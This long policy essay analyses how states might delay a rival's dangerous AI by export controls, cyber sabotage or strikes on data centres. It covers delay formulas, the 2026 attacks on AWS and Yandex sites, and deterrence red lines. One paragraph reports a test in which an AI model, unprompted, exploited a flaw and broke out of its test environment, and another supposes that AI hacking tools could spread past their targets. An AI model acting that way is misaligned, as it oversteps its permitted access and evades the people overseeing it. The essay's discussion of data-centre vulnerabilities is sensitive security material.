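A short formula explains most of this behaviour. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips grows at a constant rate g and would reach a dangerous threshold in T years. An attack today destroys a share f of the stock, but every later delivery arrives on schedule. From then on the stock is smaller than planned by a fixed amount, the chips destroyed, and the country reaches the threshold once growth has made up that amount. If K is the stock on the day of the attack and D the delay, then

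K × e^(g(T + D)) − f × K = K × e^(gT)

and solving for the delay gives

D = (1/g) × ln(1 + f × e^(−gT))

Suppose an attack destroys 90 per cent of the chips in a country whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year, so that g is about 0.92. If the country was just about to reach the threshold, the delay is about eight months. If the threshold was a year away, the delay is four months, and if it was two years away, less than two months. An earlier attack causes less delay because, at this rate of growth, the chips a country has today will make up only 40 per cent of its stock in a year's time.

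Destroying more of the stock adds little delay. Destroying half the chips at the threshold delays the rival by about five months, and destroying all of them delays it by nine months, the time the stock takes to double.

The result changes if the attacker also destroys 90 per cent of all new compute. The country then always has a tenth of what it planned and must wait for tenfold growth to make up the difference:

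D = ln(10) ÷ g

The delay is then about 2.5 years, regardless of when the attack begins. Wrecking chip plants to cut production permanently by 90 per cent has the same effect, provided the attacker also destroys 90 per cent of the installed chips. If the attacker leaves the installed chips alone, the delay is about two years when the threshold is one year away and 14 months when it is three months away, and it falls to zero as the threshold arrives. The strike model shows the same decline.

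The loss of production and continuing attacks on new data centres together remove 99 of every 100 new chips, which raises the delay to about five years. Going from 90 to 99 per cent therefore adds as much delay as removing the first 90 per cent. But the last few per cent are the hardest to destroy, because the rival will spread its remaining chips among smaller or hidden sites.

These figures are illustrative and depend heavily on the growth rate. The table shows the results for other rates, with 90 per cent losses in each case. The last column is for a defender that gives most of its surviving chips to one project.

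| Growth in compute per year | One strike, at the threshold | One strike, a year before | Continuing destruction | Continuing destruction, survivors concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 19 months | 14 months | 5.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 2.5 times | 8 months | 4 months | 2.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 4 times | 6 months | 2 months | 1.7 years | 9 months |
| 5 times | 5 months | 1 month | 1.4 years | 8 months |

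Published figures point to the lower rows, at least for the near future. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that installed compute doubles every six months, or quadruples each year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* projects that the leading laboratories could keep increasing the compute in their training runs fivefold a year for another one or two years. Part of that increase would come from moving chips to training from other uses, so the fivefold figure overstates the growth of the total stock. A rate of 2.5 is slower than either figure and therefore overstates the delay an attack would buy.

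Growth in computing power may slow even without an attack, because larger orders of chips and buildings take longer to fill. Epoch AI illustrates this by adding a year of lead time for every further tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute. If destruction continues, the delay equals the time a rival needs for tenfold growth, so an extra year of lead time would raise the delay from 2.5 years to 3.5. This may overstate the delay, because a country replacing data centres of a size it has already built knows how to build them and has suppliers ready.

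The formula treats every chip as equally useful to the leading project, although the biggest data centres probably belong to that project and would be hit first. It assumes that superintelligence has a sharp threshold, which may not be true. It also ignores improvements in algorithms and how the defending government uses the surviving chips.

### Handing the surviving chips to one project

A country's chips normally serve many companies and their customers. After an attack, the government could seize most of the remaining chips for its best AI project. In the strike model, the government gives the leading company 90% of the surviving compute and 90% of any built later. The company stops serving customers and uses all of this compute for AI research.

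This nearly cancels the effect of the medium attack on data centres and chip plants. After an attack on the supply chain alone, the leading project can end up with more compute than it would have had in peace. One example is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that frightens Washington into taking over American data centres. The blockade would reduce the number of chips in the United States but still speed up the project China most wanted to stop.

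The short formula gives the same result. If the leading project has 25 per cent of its country's compute before the attack and 90 per cent afterwards, its share grows 3.6 times. At the growth rate of 2.5, that equals 1.4 years of building, so the delay from continuing destruction shrinks from 2.5 years to about 1.1. A single strike a year before the threshold brings the threshold about six months closer instead of delaying it by four months, because the project gains more from the seized chips than it loses in the attack.

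Moving chips from serving customers to research would save more time. In the strike model, 37 per cent of the leading laboratory's compute initially goes to serving customers. Switching all of it to research would give a project 1.6 times as much research compute, equivalent to another six months of growth.

Whether the attack caused this speed-up depends on what the government would have done without it. In the same example, a government that seized the chips a year before it was due to reach the threshold, and suffered no attack, would pass the threshold at once. Compared with that, the strike causes a six-month delay. The strike model's author thinks fear of superintelligence would push governments towards both nationalisation and attack, so a rival worth attacking may already be concentrating its compute. A strike is most likely to backfire against a government that has not yet taken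 AI seriously.

Seizing chips also takes time, and a project may not be able to use them all. Training a frontier model requires chips to exchange data constantly, which is easiest inside one building. If engineers can train a model across many distant sites with little loss of efficiency, the surviving chips will work almost as well as one large data centre. If they can't, chips scattered among small sites can still run experiments and finished models but will contribute less to a frontier training run. The calculation above assumes the first case, so it underestimates the delay if distributed training remains inefficient.

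### Better algorithms

A rival that finds better algorithms needs fewer chips to recover from an attack. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that better algorithms make a given amount of compute about 3.5 times as valuable each year.

If algorithms kept improving at the same pace after an attack, effective compute would grow nearly ninefold a year instead of 2.5-fold. Continually destroying 90 per cent of compute would then delay progress by about 13 months instead of 2.5 years. Even losing 99 per cent of new chips would delay it by roughly two years instead of five.

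But researchers need chips to find better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues assume that only compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress, so in their model an attack slows algorithms and hardware together. Their equations imply that a rival held permanently to a tenth of its planned compute would eventually run 2.5 years behind its original path, the same delay as in the formula without algorithms. The delay would be shorter at first because the rival would keep the algorithms it already had. Much of the disagreement about denying a rival dangerous AI by destroying its chips is therefore about whether researchers with too few chips can still improve algorithms by thinking harder.

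Some evidence suggests that progress in algorithms depends on compute. Whitfill and colleagues use the "time horizon" measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the AI completes in half of its attempts. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, while research compute also grew at a steady rate. If progress in algorithms depends on compute, the two rates must move together, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the time horizon.

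To check part of this, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. More training compute produced longer time horizons at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and tests. They call the evidence limited because it comes from only two families and the gains flattened somewhat at the top. The comparison also holds algorithms fixed, so it can't show how many good ideas researchers would have had with fewer chips. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which weakens the assumption of one steady trend.

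One forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that forecast, an AI able to do month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. This delay comes from compute growing more slowly each year, without any attack. Over time, a lower growth rate delays AI more than the loss of a large stock of compute that is then rebuilt.

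Once AI systems automate research, the delay from destroying computing power may shrink to months. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess that effective compute would grow about a millionfold in the first year after AI fully automates research at a company trying to go as fast as possible. At that rate, a project would make up a tenfold loss in two months. But the guess is for a company that has all its chips. Automated researchers run on those chips, so destroying 90 per cent of the compute would also remove most of the researchers and probably slow the recovery.

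Gan's model gives a middle case. It covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Research speeds up as AI gets stronger, and its pace also rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it, so a project with a tenth of its planned chips still works at 32 per cent of its planned speed. Gan does not model strikes, but the model's equation for the pace of research can be used to work out their effect. A project twelve months from the end that permanently lost 90 per cent of its present and future compute would need about 25 months to finish, a delay of 13. A project three months from the end would need about eight, a delay of five. With the same growth in compute, the short formula gives a delay of 20 months in both cases. It overstates the delay when the rival is close to finishing, because the project can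 do the little research that remains even with few chips.

### What could make the delay longer

Bombing may drive away the industry's investors as well as destroy its buildings. In peacetime, it is reasonable to assume that construction will continue. News outlets claimed that half of the data centres planned in the United States for 2026 had been cancelled. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the industry and sells the data, then reported that its forecast of what the largest technology companies would build for themselves by the end of the year had changed by about 1 per cent in six months, and its forecast for space that data-centre operators rent out had changed by less than 5 per cent.

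War would make data centres a worse investment for private companies, because an attack could put a site out of action for a year or stop it from ever opening. In the Carnegie Endowment's model of data-centre finances, the time needed to get a site running affects returns more than energy costs or tax incentives do. A government could replace the private money, and probably would if it believed AI would decide its survival, but it would have to find the funds and get them through its bureaucracy while preparing for war. If growth in compute fell from 2.5 times a year to 1.5 after an attack, a single strike at the threshold would cause a delay of 19 months instead of eight.

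Damage to chip production would last longer than damage to data centres. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) points out that chip plants depend on machines and components that specialists make at single locations, so the loss of one supplier could delay production at many plants. War could also remove the demand that pays for new plants. The paper cites the chairman of Taiwan's largest chipmaker, who said its plants would not operate after a Chinese invasion. The paper predicts that rebuilding would take many years, depending on the damage.

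Experts are harder to replace than buildings, and the same paper argues that the deaths of thousands of AI specialists could set progress back by years. This scenario is a war that destroys the cities where they live, including nuclear war, which a state pursuing denial is supposed to avoid. The longest delays in the literature thus come from events resembling general war, while attacks that spare cities, researchers and the wider economy cause much shorter delays.

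### What could make it shorter

A rival can also catch up by stealing a model instead of training one. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, judges that China could very likely steal a leading American model now if it wanted to. A 2.5-year delay in training would matter little to a country that could copy a finished model after six months and still had the chips to run it. An attacker that is ahead therefore has to protect its own weights for as long as it wants the delay to last.

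Much useful knowledge spreads without theft, through published papers, staff who change jobs and the study of products on sale. Gan includes this in a scenario where a follower is six months behind the leader. The scenario's figures are illustrative targets, not measurements. To fit them, the follower has to get about 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader and the rest from its own research.

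In such a scenario, an attack on the follower's data centres would achieve little at first. If the follower lost 90 per cent of its compute, its own research would slow to about a third of its former pace, but its total progress would fall by only about 13 per cent. This is partly because Gan's model assumes that the follower needs no compute to learn from the leader. In practice, engineers need chips to test and reproduce what others have found. Still, a leader that wanted to hold back a close follower might gain more from secrecy than from bombing its data centres.

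Attacking the leader has a different effect, because the leader has nobody ahead to learn from. It also slows the attacking follower, which has less to copy as it closes the gap. In Gan's scenario, the follower starts six months behind but needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. A single strike that delayed the leader by eight months would therefore not let the follower draw level, but continuing destruction for a year or more might.

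### How much delay a state needs

Pimpale estimates that the American lead over China was about seven months. If Gan's ratio held, China would need to stop American progress for about 14 months to catch up. A state that wanted only to keep the gap from growing would need a shorter halt. Under the short formula, with 2.5-fold growth, a single strike causes a delay of at most nine months, even if it destroys every chip.

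Pimpale estimates that preparing to disarm a rival would take two to five years, so a leader that wanted to do this would need to delay its rival for that long. In the strike model, only extensive attacks cause delays in that range, and in the last year before superintelligence even the largest attacks cause a delay of no more than three years. Throughout the delay, the leader would also have to keep the rival from concentrating its chips, stealing the leader's AI models or using its nuclear weapons.

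Doubts about the length of the delay also weaken attempts to deter a rival. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, questions whether sabotage can deny progress at all, and gives this as one reason why MAIM may not deter anyone. A government that expects to lose eight months may accept the delay and build anyway. It has much more reason to stop if it expects its compute to stay at a tenth of the planned level for as long as it keeps trying. To make that threat, the attacker would have to be able to find and destroy new data centres year after year inside a nuclear power already at least partly at war with it.

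## The means of disruption, from export controls to missile strikes

A state that wants to keep a rival short of computing power can refuse to sell it chips, break into its computers or bomb its data centres. The table lists these means from least to most violent.

| Means | What it interrupts | How long the effect lasts | Can the victim tell who did it? | Use between major powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
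| Export controls | Supplies of new chips and chipmaking machines | As long as governments enforce them, less whatever the rival smuggles, rents or makes | Yes, governments announce them | The United States against China since 2022 |
| Cyberattack and covert sabotage | Training runs, stored data, power and cooling | Usually until engineers restore the systems; months if equipment breaks | Sometimes, often long afterwards | Spying and preparation, but no publicly confirmed destruction of an AI project |
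| Kinetic strikes | Buildings, chips and power supply | Weeks for essential services, months or longer for the sites | Usually at once | Ukraine against Russia in 2026, but no case between two nuclear powers |

### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a licence before selling China the most powerful AI chips, including chips that foreign plants make with American technology. The rules also cover the machines used to make such chips. Japan and the Netherlands, home to other leading makers of these machines, added their own restrictions in 2023.

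Export controls on chips reduce how many China can install next year. Controls on chipmaking machines work more slowly, by limiting how many chips China can make for itself. Neither affects chips already running in Chinese data centres, so export controls, like attacks on chip plants, achieve less as China gets closer to dangerous AI.

The United States has sometimes loosened its export controls. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the American government received a quarter of the revenue. In July 2026, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026), his administration let the Emirati AI company G42, its cloud subsidiary and American companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) obtain advanced chips without export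 licences. A government that wanted above all to deny China computing power would probably have done neither. Both decisions benefit American companies that sell chips and partners that want to buy them.

Chinese developers have two main ways around the controls. They can use chips that smugglers buy through companies in third countries. Analysts at CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Developers can also rent chips in a foreign data centre and use them over the internet, which the controls on shipping chips do little to prevent. Renting is less secure for the developer than buying smuggled chips, because the data centre's owner can cut off a customer if a government demands it.

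The strike model gives a rough idea of what better enforcement would achieve. Its author assumed that tighter controls would cut China's share of the world's AI compute from about 14 per cent to 9. If China stayed at the lower level, the short formula for a lasting loss of compute gives

D = ln(14 ÷ 9) ÷ g

or about six months when compute grows 2.5-fold a year. By the earlier calculation for a single strike, after which new chips keep arriving on schedule, destroying 90 per cent of China's chips would delay it by four months a year before the threshold, and by eight months at the threshold. Better enforcement might therefore gain about as much time as one very large bombing campaign, though governments would have to keep it up for years. China could shorten the delay by giving more of its chips to one project, as it could after an attack.

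The gap between American and Chinese models suggests that a chip shortage holds a rival back less than chip counts imply. If the United States owned all the compute outside China, it would have about six times as much as China. At 2.5-fold annual growth, China would need two years to multiply its compute by six, yet Pimpale put the lead of American models at about seven months. The comparison is crude, because American companies divide the country's chips among themselves and other countries own some of the chips outside China. But it fits the view that a follower makes up much of the difference by learning from the leader. It cannot show how large the gap would have been without export controls.

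China can also restrict supplies. *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, a 2025 article by Billy Perrigo in *Time*, reports that many parts of a modern data centre come mostly or only from Chinese factories, and that buyers wait years for some of them. The article describes a study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government on AI and security. Edouard and Jeremie Harris, who wrote the study, expect China to slow deliveries if it thinks the United States is close to superintelligence. Such delays would be hard to attribute to a Chinese decision, because parts are already scarce. They would also prolong the effect of any sabotage, since the data centre's owner would need the same parts for repairs.

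### Cyberattack and covert sabotage

Hackers can corrupt a training run's software or data, erase files, or interfere with the power and cooling systems. An insider can do similar damage by hand. Unlike export controls, these methods can stop work on chips the rival already has.

The effects of a cyberattack are usually temporary because the hardware is undamaged. Engineers disconnect the affected computers, erase them, reinstall the software from clean copies and resume training from the last checkpoint they trust. The delay is longer if they can't tell which checkpoints the attacker altered, and much longer if the attack destroys files that have no backup or breaks equipment, as Stuxnet did.

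Attackers also tend to lose a method by using it. Many intrusions depend on a flaw that the software's makers don't know about. Once an attack causes visible damage, investigators look for the flaw and the maker repairs it for all its customers, so the attacker may lose access to other targets too. Waiting is also risky, because somebody else may find the flaw or the owner may replace the system. A campaign to hold back a rival for years would therefore need a steady supply of new methods, while the rival's defenders learned from each attack.

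China appears to have prepared for such attacks on the United States. *Securing the Stack* (2026), by the American Security Project, a Washington research organisation, describes the campaign by Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. In February 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA reported with high confidence that China had kept access to American communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years. The purpose was to disrupt them in a conflict over Taiwan. The FBI identified about 200 organisations that the hackers had broken into, including a small-town utility in Massachusetts whose network they stayed in for ten months.

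The case shows that a major power can enter another's infrastructure and stay hidden for years, and that the victim can eventually identify the intruder. It does not show what would have happened if China had used its access. The closest example of destruction in the American Security Project's account comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine. In 2024 hackers associated with Ukraine's security service claimed to have virtually destroyed a data centre that served Russian military, energy and telecommunications companies. As a party to the war, Ukraine had reason to exaggerate.

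### How secure data centres are

The Harris brothers spent a year on their study and visited one large American data centre with former special-forces members who specialise in cyberespionage. They concluded that all of today's leading AI data centres are vulnerable to model theft and cheap sabotage. The published version omits the details of one attack that, in Perrigo's summary, could cost as little as $20,000 and put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year.

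The paper also describes two real attacks. In one, intruders stole intellectual property from an AI data centre belonging to a leading American technology company. In the other, an attack on a component of a similar site failed, but success would have closed the whole site for months. Both accounts come from officials and operators, and the paper names no company, so outsiders cannot check them.

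OpenAI told Perrigo that claims about weak security at its lab appeared outdated. The authors accepted that security at leading AI companies had improved somewhat over the previous year, but thought it was still far too weak to stop a government. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, agreed that Chinese attackers had a large advantage over American AI companies.

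Nobody knows how many intrusions occur at American companies' data centres, partly because, according to the American Security Project, the companies generally do not have to report them. The federal government lists 16 sectors as critical infrastructure, each with an agency responsible for its security, but data centres are not a sector of their own. No general federal rule requires background checks for their workers. In one industry survey, 61 per cent of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to American data centres, up from 40 per cent in 2024.

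Closing these gaps looks affordable. The American Security Project recommends spending at least an extra $2 billion on cyber and physical defences by 2030, compared with at least $500 billion of extra investment in computing. If $2 billion would remove the cheapest ways of attacking, the ease of sabotage in the mid-2020s may not last once governments take the threat seriously. The Harris brothers are less hopeful because they think many existing sites could never be made secure enough and would have to be replaced. If so, the old sites would remain exposed to rivals for several years while a government built new ones.

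### Hacking with AI

AI that finds software flaws quickly could make denial easier. The attacker's main difficulty is replacing each method it loses, and an automated system might find new ones faster than defenders could respond. The attacker could then disrupt one training run after another, similar to the continuing destruction that causes the longest delays in the strike model.

AI models have quickly become better at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them, reported in December 2025 that the leading models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The Gladstone study describes an OpenAI test in which the developers asked a model to retrieve a line of text from a program, but the program failed to start. Without being told to, the model searched the network, found a flaw in the machine it was running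 on, broke out of its test environment and got the text.

Neither result shows that AI can keep a government's best project out of action. Tests of hacking skill usually lack defenders who watch for intruders and change their systems in response. Defenders can also use the same models to search their own software for flaws, with full access to the code and no need to hide. This helps them less where repairs are slow, and the small utilities that supply power and water to data centres often have few computer specialists. An AI laboratory might therefore become hard to hack while the services it relies on remain vulnerable.

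A lead in AI-driven hacking would make denial easier for the leader and harder for the follower. If the United States led, for example, it could use stronger AI both to hack Chinese projects and to protect its own. This advantage weakens MAIM, which depends on the follower being able to sabotage the leader. If the two sides had nearly equal models, the result would depend more on how quickly each could repair its systems.

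The incident in OpenAI's test also suggests a danger for a state that wants a limited attack. An AI system told to disrupt one training run might break into other networks on the way. The victim would see only the system's actions, and could reasonably conclude that the attacker had intended a much larger attack.

### The Iranian attacks on Amazon's data centres

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. On 1 March Iranian drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power and storage to businesses and governments. Another drone damaged a site in Bahrain when it landed nearby. The American Security Project calls the strikes the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres able to run AI.

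Iran's Fars News Agency said the attackers chose the Bahrain site to identify how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. According to *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026), the American military runs some of its computing on AWS, including Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence tasks. Nobody has established publicly whether the attacks interrupted that work.

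About 60 AWS services went down in the region, as 404 Media reported in *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. They included rented servers, file storage, databases and the console customers use to manage them. The failures spread to customers' own products, and payments, delivery apps and business software stopped working for some users. Several of the largest Emirati banks reported problems with their apps and telephone services, although The National could not confirm in *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) that the AWS damage was the cause. A person familiar with the matter later told Reuters that the AWS failures had affected some banking, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

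Some customers recovered within days, including the ride-hailing company Careem, which was fully working again by the Tuesday after the attacks (Tech Newsday, *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE*). AWS divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones", which are groups of data centres. The zones are some distance apart but within 100 kilometres of one another. If one data centre fails, others in its zone take over. Mike Chapple, a computing professor quoted in *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026), said that losing several data centres in a zone could leave too little capacity for all the work.

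The buildings took far longer to recover than the customers did, and AWS kept lengthening its estimates. On 3 March it expected restoring full power and connections to take at least a day. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) quoted its warning that the whole recovery would be "prolonged". Further attacks damaged a second zone in Bahrain in April and took the whole region offline. AWS then told customers that restoring normal operations in the UAE would take several months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. Water from fire-suppression systems had damaged equipment, and an uneasy truce made it risky to start repairs.

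On 15 September, more than six months after the first attack, AWS gave up on recovering what remained in Bahrain and in one of the three UAE zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that the company was still working on the other two UAE zones. AWS promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027. Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach, according to The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network* (2026).

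The case is strong evidence that an attacker with drones can reach large data centres and put them out of use for more than half a year. Fences, guards and cameras protect the sites from intruders on the ground but not from aircraft. Winter-Levy told EnterpriseAM that data centres are soft targets because they are sprawling, publicly mapped and hard to protect against drones.

Iran's strikes on cloud sites are weaker evidence about denying a major power dangerous AI. The sites served many customers, and Iran had no apparent plan to stop a frontier training run. They stood in two small states with American military bases, and the war had already begun, so Iran did not have to decide whether hitting data centres was worth starting a war. Amazon could also direct its customers to data centres in other countries. A Chinese or American project that had lost its largest data centres would have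 fewer alternatives, especially if its government would not trust foreign data centres with the model.

EnterpriseAM reported in October that construction on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf had continued since the attacks without any broad stoppage, despite sharply higher insurance costs and renewed Iranian threats. Microsoft announced in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030. But some developers' boards have become more cautious about new commitments, and the American companies that EnterpriseAM contacted would not discuss their future plans.

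Gulf governments and companies are adapting instead of leaving. The UAE is considering spreading a planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country, and it has looked at underground and blast-resistant buildings. A later attack would face more targets, and they would be better protected. Both measures cost money, and Winter-Levy thinks they make the economics of building in the region less certain. An attacker can therefore slow a rival's growth a little just by forcing it to protect what it builds.

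### Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centres

In October 2026 Ukraine attacked data centres in Russia, a nuclear-armed state. On 8, 9 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones hit three sites belonging to Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and develops its own AI models. They then hit a data centre and AI hub of Sberbank, the country's largest bank, and a data centre belonging to the social network VKontakte. The attacks followed Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, according to *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune.

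Yandex had practised for losing one of its six data centres but lost the use of three within four days. Failures spread to banking, online shopping, ride-hailing and the courts. Russian rules require companies to keep their data in Russia, so Yandex could not move its work abroad as Amazon had. Air defences near the sites failed to stop the drones, for unclear reasons. Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group said that Russia had too few air defences to cover such a large country.

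Yandex nevertheless recovered its main services by the end of October. In a live broadcast on 2 December, the company said that its engineers had opened a replacement cloud zone in 13 days, a job that usually takes months (summarised in Ведомости, *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы*, 2026). The new zone offered fewer services at first. Yandex Cloud also permanently lost 2.84 per cent of its customers' data (Tom's Hardware, *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*). The Serbian newspaper Kurir repeated an estimate that full repairs could take up to six months (*PUTINOV VELIKI PLAN DOŽIVEO TEŽAK UDARAC!*). A company under pressure can thus restore its most important services much faster than it can repair all the damage.

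Reports disagree about how much the attacks damaged Russian AI. Mikhail Klimarev, head of the activist group Internet Protection Society, said that they set Russia "far behind in the AI race". One of the Yandex sites housed two of the company's three supercomputers. But Yandex, which has an obvious reason to play down its losses, said on 26 October that all three were unharmed, that it had moved them to safer places, and that they would go back to training language models (The Moscow Times, *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says*, 2026). If this is true, Ukraine put the buildings out of use without destroying their most valuable chips. The supercomputers were still offline more than two weeks after the first attack, so Yandex lost at least that much time.

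The sites that Ukraine hit held about 11 per cent of Russia's data-centre capacity. Russia's computing power grows slowly, so it would take longer to recover from that loss than a country whose computing power more than doubled every year, which would hardly be delayed. Kurir reports that the region around Moscow expected only 66 megawatts of new capacity in 2026, a third of what developers had planned, because the electricity grid is near its limits. Russia also makes few of the advanced processors that AI needs, and sanctions make foreign equipment hard to buy. Export controls and strikes reinforce each other, because a country that cannot buy replacement chips takes longer to make up for those it loses. The United States and China are less short of chips and can build much faster.

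## Deciding when to act and against which projects

Iran and Ukraine were already at war when they attacked data centres, so neither needed to show that a target held a dangerous AI. A state at peace with its rival has a harder decision because it must distinguish a dangerous AI project from ordinary ones early enough to stop it, and with enough confidence to justify the risk of war.

A state that pursues denial needs a red line, the point at which it would act, even if it never announces one. Attacking every large AI project would mean attacking most of its rival's computing industry, but if the state waits for proof that a project is dangerous, the rival may already have superintelligence by then.

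Hendrycks and colleagues suggest drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development without human researchers. Thousands of AIs working this way might turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and people would have little oversight of the work. The red line therefore addresses both the fear of domination and the fear of losing control.

### Early action and late evidence

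Several things favour attacking early. The rival has fewer data centres to hit and has not yet trained a dangerous model that it could copy to another site. Early attacks on chip plants also cause more delay than later ones, although a single early strike on data centres causes less delay than a later one.

But most of the evidence of danger appears late. David Abecassis, who wrote *Refining MAIM* for MIRI, points out that developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at tasks such as finding flaws in software. Developers also add abilities after the main training run, through further training (post-training) and software that helps the model complete long tasks. A project can therefore look ordinary during its largest and most visible run and become dangerous afterwards. Barnett and Scher think rivals could sabotage a large run fairly easily but might get no early warning of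 a small amount of post-training on an existing model.

A government may know little about AI projects in its own country, and a foreign government has even less access to them. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warns that leading laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do, so a breakthrough may catch governments unprepared.

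Barnett and Scher use the term "breakout time" for the time a country would need to advance secretly beyond the level its rivals permit. The rivals must detect the project and respond within that time. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. Abecassis reports that others think this transition could happen too fast for anyone to respond, and argues that a state reacting at that stage has little margin for error anyway. In Gan's model, even a lasting loss of most of a project's chips would delay it by only a few months if it were nearly finished, which supports Abecassis's caution.

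Abecassis would therefore move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can observe both more easily than a model's abilities. But harmless companies also make chips and build data centres, so this line would hold back many useful AI systems along with the dangerous ones. Abecassis accepts this because he wants to prevent advanced AI development altogether. A state that only wants to stop one project from getting too far ahead would be taking on a much larger task than it intended.

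### What a rival can observe

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that MAIM depends on states seeing more of each other's work than they can. States would mostly watch chips, computing power and data centres, although new algorithms and model designs may matter as much. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after building it with far less money and infrastructure than American developers used for their best models. It surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. R1 shows that a government can miss an important advance even by a company that publishes its models, though it does not show that a small project could reach superintelligence unnoticed, because R1 was not a dangerous system.

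Arnold also expects progress to come in spurts, perhaps faster than intelligence services can report it, and to be spread across many laboratories. He counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, and thinks Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate. Spying on laboratories can raise tensions, because an agent who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, and the rival cannot tell whether the agent came to check its progress or steal its methods.

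Analysts disagree about the size of the American lead over China even when they compare models that anyone can test. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put it at two to three months, while Pimpale put it at seven. A government that planned to act only when the gap became dangerous would have to measure it more precisely, and would have to do so for models its rival had not released.

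A rival's intentions are harder still to judge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" have almost entirely constructed the story that China is racing America to superintelligence. The paper adds that China may feel compelled to race if that story becomes widely accepted. China, in turn, cannot easily separate American business from American defence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that the American government has made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for military uses of AI.

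Barnett and Scher point out that for mutual sabotage to keep AI development slow, each project's security must be strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing its models, yet weak enough for rival governments to see its progress and interfere. A company would probably find it hard to aim for that level, since most measures against criminals also hinder spies. If a rival kept fortifying its project despite repeated warnings, Hendrycks and Khoja would take this as confirmation of its hostile intentions, but the rival might only be protecting its models from theft.

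### Whether a vague red line can deter

Wildeford and Delaney think mutual sabotage would probably fail because it lacks most of what makes nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and knows whom to retaliate against. AI development has no equivalent event. A rival can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war (a tactic called salami slicing). They add that people regard training an AI as normal but a missile strike on a data centre as unacceptable, so leaders would have to be very sure of the danger before ordering a strike.

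Michael Mazarr of RAND has similar doubts. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he finds it hard to imagine intelligence about a rival's AI that would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give one country complete dominance. If he is right, a red line would be less necessary, though there would also be no obvious place to draw one.

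Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The red line must be one that the rival cannot avoid crossing if it does the unwanted thing, and that the threatening state can monitor and communicate clearly. That state must also be able and willing to carry out its threat, the threatened harm must exceed what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival's leaders must take both into account. Abecassis considers MAIM's main weakness to be the lack of a clear red line that states can monitor.

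Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot threaten to punish a violation that only inspections would reveal. To obtain inspections, it would have to threaten something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI.

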